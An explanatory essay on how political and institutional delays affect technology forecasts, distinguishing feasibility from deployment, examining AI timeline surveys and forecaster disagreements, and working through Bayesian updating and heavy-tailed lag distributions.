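# How political and institutional delays change technology forecasts, and why deployment trails feasibility

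## Feasibility, deployment and what a timeline forecast says

Technology forecasting means estimating when people will be able to build something, how well it will work and when others will use it. Governments use these estimates to plan laws and budgets, and companies use them to plan factories. Some researchers now publish new estimates for artificial intelligence (AI) every few months.

Many of these estimates don't distinguish between when a technology first becomes possible at some level of quality and cost and when a hospital or ministry comes to depend on it, which can be years later. In between, people have to turn the technology into a product, buy it, test it, check that it complies with the law and train staff, and an election or a scandal can change the plan at any point. So a technology's absence from government offices is weak evidence that nobody can build it, and a successful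 demonstration is weak evidence that offices will soon have it.

### One system, four dates

Imagine a country with fifty regional benefit agencies and a program that checks welfare claims. The program reads each form and its supporting papers, compares them with the rules, and recommends payment, refusal or a closer look. Officials have decided in advance that it must get 98% of claims right, on claims as they actually arrive, and cost less than £4 per claim.

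In 2027 a university team's software gets 98% of claims right in a test on old claims that assistants have already typed up and tidied. Each claim costs £60 to process, and accuracy drops on handwritten forms. By 2029, with better models and cheaper computing, a good developer could build software that meets the full standard. One agency starts to rely on the software in 2032, and its clerks stop checking every claim from scratch. The twenty-sixth agency starts to rely on it in 2040.

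| What happens | Invented date | Term |
|---|---|---|
| It works in a laboratory | 2027 | none; the standard is not yet met |
| It could work at the stated quality and cost | 2029 | feasibility date |
| A first agency relies on it | 2032 | deployment date, first agency |
| Most agencies rely on it | 2040 | deployment date, most agencies |

The *feasibility date* is when a well-resourced developer could build a system that does the task at the stated quality and cost. Here that is 2029. If the officials had asked only for accuracy on tidy claims at any price, it would have been 2027, so two forecasters who agree on every fact can still give feasibility dates two years apart. Because the date depends on what a developer could build, it is still 2029 even if no company builds the product until 2031. Outsiders will then struggle to identify the date, because a public demonstration shows only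 that the system was feasible by that time.

The *deployment date* is when a stated user, or a stated share of users, relies on the system in ordinary work. A signed contract does not count, nor does a trial in which clerks redo every claim by hand. For the claims software, the deployment date is 2032 for the first agency and 2040 for most agencies. The *deployment lag* is the time from the feasibility date to the deployment date, which is three years for the first agency and eleven for most agencies. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its first users to most of its possible users, takes up eight of those eleven years.

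Deployment can also come before feasibility, as when an agency under pressure relies on software that does not yet meet the standard. In welfare, the errors fall on people who need the money. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) gave the example of a slight mismatch in reported income between two applications, which can push people off programmes for which they qualify.

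Other writers divide the sequence slightly differently. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that people can use), adoption (the decision of a person or firm to use one) and diffusion (the social process by which adoption rises). They expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, but their terms are useful even if that prediction is wrong. In the programming example from Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the method, the AI code editor is the product, and individuals making simple apps are the early adopters. He also described a big gap between models and products, and warned that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. Adoption in their sense is a decision, so it usually comes some time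 before deployment as defined here.

A forecast about AI checking benefit claims has to name the task as well as the user, because some checks are already in use while others are only funded or being tested. The US Social Security Administration already uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims for review, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) noted. Florida's lawmakers have included an AI system that checks eligibility for food aid in the state's 2027 budget, according to Axios. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that selects claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the department's assurance that staff will make all the decisions.

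Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shows why wide use can trail a first trial. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) that the department pilots and refines new methods before scaling them. It serves around 23 million people, and it must follow benefit law, protect sensitive data and keep payments reliable while it experiments. One of its newer powers uses bank data to check eligibility and need not involve AI. The measure is in a "test-and-learn phase" before the department scales it further, according to a ministerial answer of November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It can apply to three benefits, and adding a fourth would require regulations that Parliament approves, even if the software improved.

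### A timeline is a spread of dates

A *timeline*, in the forecaster's sense, is a forecast of when something will happen. The event needs stating first. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed half a dozen events that people have in mind when they discuss AI timelines, and kept the time until a system has a given capability apart from the time until some effect in the physical world. The first is close to a feasibility date, and the second usually needs some deployment. (Surveys often blur the two in the wording of their questions.)

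Once the event is defined, a timeline forecast should give probabilities over dates. A good example is *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give separate forecasts for an "Automated Coder", which they define as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition doesn't require the company to fire anyone, so the milestone is closer to feasibility than to deployment.

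| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. The range between the outer columns should contain the true date 80% of the time, if the forecaster judges uncertainty well.

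In his row, Lifland gives the Automated Coder a 10% chance of existing by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070, which leaves 10% for later or never. These figures don't fix the probability that it arrives during 2030 itself, but they allow a rough estimate. The probability of arrival averages about 15 percentage points a year between the first two dates and about one point a year between the last two. Since 2030 begins at the median, Lifland probably gave that year less than one chance in six. Shortening his "50% by 2030" to "Lifland says 2030" therefore attributes to him a claim he thinks is very likely false.

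A planner who compares only the medians would also miss most of the disagreement. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are a little over two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Both think the milestone could come very soon, but they differ over how likely it is that something will make it take much longer than expected.

Another common summary is the *mode*, the single most likely date. These distributions have a long tail of late dates, so the mode usually falls before the median. This caused confusion over *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which AI becomes superhuman in that year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had already written as much at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he suggested reading the scenario as roughly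 an "80th percentile fast" case.

### Revisions and conditions

A *revision* is the change between two forecasts of the same event made at different times. For example, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, about a year and a half earlier. The two dates can be compared directly because both are the same forecaster's median for the same event.

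Several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complained that the articles had compared the old modal year with newer numbers of a different kind, in one case a median. Kokotajlo did push back his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. But measuring that change from the modal year of 2027 overstates the delay by about a year.

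Two forecasts can also differ because they rest on different assumptions. A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated assumption is true. An *all-things-considered forecast* accounts for the chance of wars, laws, recessions and other interruptions. For the invented claims software, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that a first agency will use it by 2032 if no court forbids automated recommendations. If she thinks a ban is possible and would delay adoption, her all-things-considered forecast must be below 60%.

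Forecasters do not always know whether they are predicting feasibility or deployment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports in its appendix that the group's supporting documents had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but in practice the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to make their future forecasts conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible.

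The forecasters still call their August results "all-things-considered", which can mislead readers. They mean that a forecaster has used judgement to adjust the output of their mathematical model. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% probability of the Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. Such adjustments account for flaws in the model and unknown technical obstacles, but not for a law that halts development, so the August forecasts are conditional in the sense used here.

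A forecast's conditions determine how later events affect it. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If governments imposed a pause in the spring of 2027 and no such system appeared, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition had failed. The pause alone would give the group no reason to revise its conditional forecast, but anyone with an all-things-considered forecast would have to revise it immediately. Mowshowitz made this distinction in his reply. He put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and said he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end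 of 2028 if nobody acts to slow down. He added that collective action by the laboratories or governments would lengthen the timelines.

### Shocks

Such a pause would be a *shock*, an unexpected political or institutional event that increases or decreases how fast people can build or use something.

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits that allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company, to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver. The suspension took effect immediately, and the department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could continue engineering work on the roads but could not run its commercial service. Forecasters clearly had reason to move Cruise's deployment date later. The effect on feasibility forecasts is harder to judge. The department's grounds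 included that the vehicles' performance made them unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. A forecaster who had taken Cruise's cars as proof that driverless taxis already met the required standard now had reason to doubt it. A suspension over missing paperwork would have delayed the service without raising that doubt.

Emergency funding made COVID-19 vaccines available sooner. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, and by the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Companies combined clinical trial phases or ran them side by side, and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished.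 In some cases the government bore the financial risk of making doses of a vaccine that might fail. Americans received the first shots on 14 December 2020, roughly a year after exploratory research began.

Money was not the only cause. The auditors scored each vaccine by technology readiness level, which ranks a technology's maturity by the development steps completed. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) concluded that development had generally followed traditional practice on a compressed schedule, and that some companies had saved time by using data from earlier vaccines of the same type. Supply still lagged well behind the development of a working vaccine. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Staff at one vaccine plant told the auditors that they had waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship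 within a week.

Cases like these raise three practical questions for forecasters. How do people revise their forecast dates after a shock or a delay, and how should they? Once a technology is feasible, how long does it usually take to deploy, and what takes up the time? When, if ever, is slow or interrupted deployment a reason to expect slower progress in the technology's capabilities?

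## How survey wording mixes feasibility with adoption

One way to estimate a deployment lag in advance is to ask experts when something will be feasible and when people will use it, then subtract the first date from the second. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, appears to allow this. It reported the answers that 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues gave in autumn 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2116 that machines could do the same for every occupation.

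Both questions were about feasibility, so the 69-year gap between their answers doesn't measure how long employers would take to adopt the machines. Much of the gap may come from the wording and arrangement of the questions.

### Every task and every occupation

The task question was about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question was about *full automation of labour*, which arrives once all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

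Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so if anything the occupation date should come first. The survey assigned its questions at random, so differences between respondents can't explain much of the gap. The task forecast is based on 1,714 respondents and the occupation forecast on 774.

Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the same data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and calculated more points on each curve using the original method. The gap is much wider at the late end than at the early end.

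| Chance that it is feasible | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

The year 2843 comes from a minority of respondents who gave full automation little chance even by 2500, and it is not a sound basis for planning. But the gap between tasks and occupations appears even without curve-fitting. Among respondents asked to name a date for a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations.

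Grace and her colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent put a 50% chance of full automation of labour a century away.

### What might cause the gap

Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know the cause, and offered several candidates.

One explanation is that respondents read adoption into the occupation question despite the instruction. The researchers thought this possible because of what they saw when testing the questions. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a post on the survey's methods, describes test respondents taking the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. "Full automation of labour" suggests an economy in which people no longer work, and a respondent who pictures that economy will add years to allow for delays by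 employers, unions and regulators.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a specialist review published in April 2026, reads the question this way, saying that the occupation measure "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The definition requires only capability. This shows that careful readers can make the mistake, though it doesn't prove that respondents did.

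The spread of answers fits the same explanation. Adamczewski found that opinion on the occupation question was extremely polarised for 2080 and 2100, with one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Answers to the task question were not as strongly split. We would expect two clusters if some respondents were forecasting feasibility and others adoption, but they could also simply disagree about the technology.

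Another possible explanation for the difference between the forecasts is that only the task question asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The occupation forecast therefore allows for wars and other upheavals.

A rough calculation suggests that the possibility of disruption can't explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. Suppose that without a disruption both events would happen on the same date. By 2051 the task forecast is slightly above 50% and the occupation forecast is 20%. If *p* is the chance of reaching 2051 without a major disruption, the occupation forecast should be at least *p* × 50%. Since that forecast is 20%, *p* can be at most 40%. Respondents would then have to expect, on average, at least a 60% chance of a major disruption to science within 28 years. Some may have been that pessimistic, but this seems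 too high for the group's average.

The order of the questions may matter too. Before the question about full automation of labour, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. (Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice.) Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may give a later date for all jobs. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

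The survey can't separate these effects, because the occupation question differed from the task question in several ways at once. A future round could separate them by giving random groups the occupation question with and without the assumption about science, and with and without the preceding jobs. Until someone runs that test, the 69-year gap is not an estimate of a deployment lag, because nobody knows how much of it, if any, reflects expected adoption.

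This also makes it hard to say what "AI researchers think". Adamczewski found that the task date had received far more coverage than the occupation date. The organisers themselves led with the task forecast in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), though they acknowledged that leaving out the occupation answers biased it. Adamczewski preferred to merge the two sets of answers, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. (He also aggregated by medians where the original used means, so merging doesn't account for all of the change.) Merging makes sense if everyone was forecasting the same event. But if some of the occupation group were forecasting adoption, 2073 is a blend of feasibility and deployment dates, and a planner can't use it as an estimate of either.

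### Asking for a year or for a probability

The answer format has a separate effect. For every date question, half the respondents received three fixed time spans, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave a probability for each. The other half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a number of years for each. On the task question, the 50% point was 34 years away for the group given fixed years and 17 years away for the group given fixed probabilities.

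Counted from 2023, those answers give dates of roughly 2057 and 2040. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, with equal weight on each format.

Respondents asked when an event would have a 50% chance of happening gave a median answer of 20 years, but those asked for its chance of happening within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Grace and colleagues had also found in earlier rounds that asking about fixed years produced later forecasts, and they do not know which format is more accurate. Because they used both formats for tasks and for occupations, this effect can't explain the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. It does show that changing the question format alone can move a median forecast by 17 years.

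Comparisons over time are more reliable when the wording stays the same. Grace noted that the survey has used almost identical questions in every round, so any quirks in them should affect each round similarly. The combined task forecast moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Even the slower format's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years, so the answer format alone can't explain the change. The occupation forecast also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

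The 2023 survey's answers are no longer the newest. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round, and the organisers summed up its findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and judged that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. The 2023 survey is still useful for studying how wording changes answers, but its 2047 date is a poor guide to what researchers expect now.

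### A product on sale, and a panel that agrees

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) takes a different approach. It is the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments).

In spring 2026 the panel answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it much more specifically. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

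That last requirement puts the event somewhere between feasibility and deployment. If a laboratory built such a system but kept it to itself, it would have shown feasibility without meeting the definition. The system would meet the definition once it went on sale, even if no hospital or ministry relied on it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the definition requires innovation but not adoption.

The panel's median expert gave 2050, which looks close to the 2047 of the 2023 survey. The two dates describe quite different events:

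| | Task question, 2023 | LEAP's AGI question, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist | a system that someone could build | a system on sale |
| Work covered | every task | non-physical tasks |
| Standard | better than human workers | better than the 90th-percentile professional, on at least 90% of tasks |
| Cost | below human labour | up to five times human labour |
| Condition on the date | no major disruption to science | most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
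| 50% date | 2047 | 2050 |

Some of these differences, such as the looser cost limit and the exclusion of physical work, should make LEAP's date earlier. Others, such as the need for a product and for a majority of panellists to recognise it, should make the date later. The two medians may be close only because these differences cancel out, or because the panellists answered more than two years later, when newer systems were available.

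The LEAP question also sets a condition that changes what its 2050 median means. Panellists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert put it at 80%. They then gave a year, assuming this happens. The 2050 median therefore implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s, judging by the 75% point of the conditional forecast, which is 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from separate answers don't combine exactly. In its heading, the institute left out the condition and reported a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050".

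A footnote in the same post defines the event differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition has no cost limit, and top performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. Anyone quoting the forecast should include the full definition.

### The 23% that was not a probability

An earlier LEAP question caused an open dispute. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and panellists estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. The average estimate was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) first reported this figure as the average expert's probability that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

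The blogger titotal explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why the difference matters, and credited Yarrow Bouchard with spotting the error. In a slightly modified version of titotal's example, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if not, because people will disagree about what happened. She should therefore expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of panellists to choose "rapid". Reporting that answer as her probability of rapid progress would overstate her belief by more than half.

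Her best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP penalises the squared error, so she should answer 36%, the average. If it penalised the absolute error, she should answer 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few people will work this out in the middle of a survey, especially when the question and its scenarios run to three and a half pages. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

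The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. The report now says the average expert predicts that "23% of LEAP panelists" will pick the rapid scenario, and a critic's update to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted the same change there. The institute also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas a panel vote gives a definite result to score forecasts against. It added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that this was fair.

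But correcting the report can't change what respondents meant by their answers. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, while others estimated the share of the panel that would vote for it, so the 23% average mixes the two. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and scoring forecasts with a separate question about the panel's vote, which seems a better design.

Bouchard also objected, in reply to titotal, that even the slow scenario assumed a lot. It had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers "in some modern homes" by the end of 2030. Bouchard worried that such an ambitious baseline would pull answers towards fast progress. The detail about homes also again confuses feasibility with use. If robots could do these chores in 2030 but no household had bought one, a panellist would have to decide whether the scenario had come true.

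LEAP has asked clearer questions about deployment, such as one on the share of US work hours in which AI assists. The median expert expected this share to reach 18%, about four times the level at the time.

### A checklist for forecast questions

Before comparing two forecasts, or treating the gap between them as a lag, a reader can check the following:

- Does the event require a system that someone could build, a product on sale, or people relying on it in ordinary work?
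- Which tasks count, and how good and how cheap must the system be?
- What does the question ask forecasters to assume, and does the other forecast assume the same?
- Is the answer a date, a probability or a share of people, and did the survey fix the years or the probabilities?
- Who will decide whether the event has happened?
- Does the published summary match the question that respondents saw?

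## What an observed delay should do to a forecast

When an expected date passes and nothing has happened, a forecaster has to decide how to update her forecast. Suppose a benefits agency announces that it will start relying on claims-checking software on 1 July, then misses that date. The deployment date has moved later, but it is less clear whether the delay is also evidence that the software isn't good enough. If it is, the feasibility date should move later too.

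How strongly a missed launch date suggests a problem with an agency's software depends on how often the agency is late with software that works. If it launches nearly everything late, it would probably have missed the date even if the software was ready, so the miss is weak evidence. If it normally launches working software on time, a miss is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the software.

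A forecaster can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, to calculate how much a missed launch date should change her forecast. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that the technology will be ready by the launch date, meaning that it meets the stated quality and cost. She is sure the agency will miss the date if the technology isn't ready, and thinks there is a 60% chance it will miss the date even if the technology is ready. In 100 such launches, the technology would not be ready in 30, and all 30 would be late. It would be ready in the other 70, and 42 of those would be late anyway. The technology would therefore be ready in 42 of the 72 late launches, so a missed date lowers the chance that it was ready from 70% to 58%.

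As a formula, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(ready | late) = P(late | ready) × P(ready) ÷ [P(late | ready) × P(ready) + P(late | not ready) × P(not ready)]

= 0.6 × 0.7 ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3) = 0.58

The 12 percentage points that readiness loses go to later feasibility dates. With a different kind of agency, the same miss gives a very different result:

| Chance that the agency is late with ready technology | Chance of readiness after a miss (70% before) |
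|---|---|
| 20% | 32% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 90% | 68% |

A delay is strong evidence about the technology only where the adopter is normally fast. The dispute over whether slow adoption of AI shows that AI is weak is partly about whether its adopters are normally fast. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, which suggests that they read too much into delays by slow adopters and too little into delays by fast ones.

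### A delay with a known outside cause

Suppose a budget dispute had shut down the government in June, so the agency could not have launched anything on 1 July. All 100 of the imagined launches would then be late, 70 of them with ready technology, so the chance of readiness would stay at 70%. If the forecaster hears about the shutdown only after cutting her estimate to 58%, she should raise it back to 70%.

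This is called *explaining away*. *Probabilistic Reasoning as Information Compression by Multiple Alignment, Unification and Search* quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which finding a second explanation for a fact makes the first less credible. In his example, a burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but a radio report of an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, makes a burglary less likely. The earthquake is evidence about the burglary only because the alarm rang. Likewise, a shutdown alone is no evidence about software quality, but once a date has been missed, the shutdown makes poor software a less likely explanation.

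The outside cause has to be big enough to account for the delay. A two-week shutdown does not explain a launch that is a year late. When the cause may or may not explain the delay, the forecaster can make a partial correction. If the shutdown alone had a 50% chance of delaying a launch that would otherwise have been on time, the chance of missing the date even with ready technology rises from 60% to 80%, and the probability that the technology is ready after a miss is 65%. She should also prefer causes she can check independently, because an agency with faulty software has a reason to blame the budget dispute.

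Learning of an outside cause for a delay should sometimes make the forecaster more suspicious of the software. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* derives the condition under which explaining away holds, and shows that the effect can reverse when two causes work mainly in combination. Its example is a fire, which needs both flammable material and something to ignite it, so once smoke has been seen, evidence of one raises belief in the other. The same could happen at an agency whose staff can usually fix faults before the launch, if the inspectors who must approve every fix go on strike. The strike delays only software that needed fixing, so if the launch is late and the forecaster then learns of the strike, she should consider a fault more likely.

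### The software, the agency or institutions in general

The expectation of a July launch rested on at least two beliefs: that the software would be ready and that the agency would act quickly enough. A missed launch shows that at least one of them was false, but not which. Philosophers of science call this Duhem's problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that we can use probability theory to calculate how much each belief should change when only the combination has been tested.

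Suppose the forecaster thinks the agency is equally likely to be prompt or slow. When the technology is ready, a prompt agency misses 20% of its dates and a slow one misses all of them. The average is 60%, the same figure used for the agency earlier.

| | Before the miss | After the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ready software, prompt agency | 35% | 10% |
| Ready software, slow agency | 35% | 49% |
| Unready software, prompt agency | 15% | 21% |
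| Unready software, slow agency | 15% | 21% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The chance that the software is ready falls from 70% to 58%, as it did earlier, but the chance that the agency is slow rises from 50% to 69%. With these numbers, the miss changes her view of the agency more than her view of the software, and the most likely explanation is that the software works and the agency is slow.

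The two beliefs are now linked, although they were independent before. If she looks up the agency's past launches and finds that it is always late, her probability of readiness goes back to 70%, but if it is usually prompt, that probability drops to 32%. So after a miss, a forecaster can learn a good deal about the technology by studying the agency.

Blaming the agency for a delay without checking the cause is risky. Gershman (2019) discusses the nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of a known one. That led to the discovery of Neptune. He then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which other astronomers even reported seeing. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later showed that the fault lay in Newton's theory.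 Similarly, a forecaster who blames bureaucracy for every missed launch will sometimes be right, but will sometimes overlook a flaw in the forecast's own assumptions.

A missed forecast can also change what a forecaster believes about institutions in general, and so about agencies that haven't tried to launch yet. She can apply what she learned about readiness to any agency that needs the same software to do the same task to the same standard. But she can apply what she learned about speed only to agencies that share the cause of the delay, such as a national procurement law. The resignation of one agency's technical director wouldn't slow the others.

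She also gave a second agency a 50% chance of being slow. If the same law would make both agencies slow, the first agency's miss raises the second's chance to 69% too. If the causes are specific to each agency, the second's chance stays at 50%. If she can't tell which is true and thinks both are equally likely, it rises to about 60%.

Several delays are also much weaker evidence that a technology isn't ready when they share a cause. If three agencies miss their dates, each for its own reasons, the chance that the software is ready falls from 70% to 34%. If the same procurement law makes all three prompt or slow together, the chance falls only to 54%, because after the first miss the forecaster already suspects that the law is slowing them all. Success elsewhere can be far more informative. If a second agency launches the same software on the same kind of claims, the software was ready, and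 if the causes of slowness are local, the chance that the first agency is slow rises to 83%.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared thousands of finished IT projects from US federal agencies and private firms and found no significant difference in the pattern of large cost overruns. This is a reason to hesitate before treating one government failure as a lesson about government alone, though the finding concerns costs rather than delays and doesn't prove that agencies and firms are alike.

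### Projects that haven't finished

As the months pass and the agency still hasn't acted, the forecaster learns that the lag is longer than the time she has waited, *t*. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation, because she knows that the lag exceeds *t* but not how long it will be.

Leaving out unfinished (censored) cases makes lags look much too short. Suppose ten agencies try to adopt software that already works. Four succeed, after one, two, two and three years, and the other six are still trying after four years. The average lag among the successes is two years, but the other six have already waited twice that long. If agencies finish at a constant rate, we can estimate the average lag by dividing the total years of waiting by the number of successes. The four successes account for 8 years and the six unfinished projects for 24, so the estimate is 32 divided by 4, or eight years.

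Cancelled projects are a further problem, because their lag may never end. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had to leave them out because organisations tend not to track how such projects finally performed, but noted that including them would have made the results worse.

How much longer an unfinished project will take depends on the shape of the distribution of lags. If the completion rate is constant, so that an agency still working in its sixth year is as likely to finish that year as it was in its second, the expected remaining time never changes. *Estimation of mean residual life* (2017) gives this result for the exponential distribution, which describes such waits. With an average lag of three years, an agency that has waited six years can still expect to wait three more.

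When a lag is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very long waits are rare but not negligible, the expected remaining time grows as the wait goes on. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a wait exceeds *t* is (*u* ÷ *t*)^α, where *u* is the shortest possible wait and a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) shows that after a wait of *t*, the expected remaining time is *t* ÷ (α − 1), provided α is above 1. If α is 2, a wait that has already lasted three years will last three more on average.

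| Years waited so far | Average years still to go, constant rate | Average years still to go, Pareto with exponent 2 | Pareto: even chance of finishing within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 months |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 30 months |

The last column matters for planning. After three years, the Pareto project has a 50% chance of finishing within another 15 months, but a few extremely long waits raise the average remaining wait to three years. Someone who hears "three more years on average" and schedules nothing for the next two will often be unprepared when the project finishes.

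This growth in proportion to age is sometimes called Lindy's law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, derives the converse, that if expected remaining life is always proportional to age, lifetimes must follow a power law (the family that includes the Pareto distribution).

Deployment lags could have heavy tails simply because some agencies are slower than others. Suppose each agency's chance of finishing stays the same from year to year, but some agencies have a higher chance than others. The quick agencies tend to finish early, so an agency still waiting after five years is probably a slow one, and its expected remaining time is longer than a newcomer's. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest another reason, that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a problem in one can cause problems in many. They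 simulated projects with 300 components, gave one component an overrun and let it spread, and the totals followed a power law.

Their real projects did too, in both time and cost. Across 962 projects, the ratio of actual to planned duration had a power-law tail with an exponent of 3.3. This exponent describes the probability density (how thickly the cases lie around each value). The formula above uses α, which describes the chance of exceeding a value and is smaller by one, so α is 2.3. For a project planned to take two years that has already taken four, the expected remaining time is 4 ÷ (2.3 − 1), or about three years. Using 3.3 by mistake would give less than two years.

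When a forecaster has no data on comparable lags, *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) provides a way to estimate the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. If it has never happened, Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary occurrence. The chance that it happens within the next *m* years, after *n* years without it, is then *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*). After three years without success, the chance of success is 50% within the next three years and 75% within the next nine. The distribution of waiting times has an even heavier tail than the Pareto example, so heavy that the average remaining wait is infinite.

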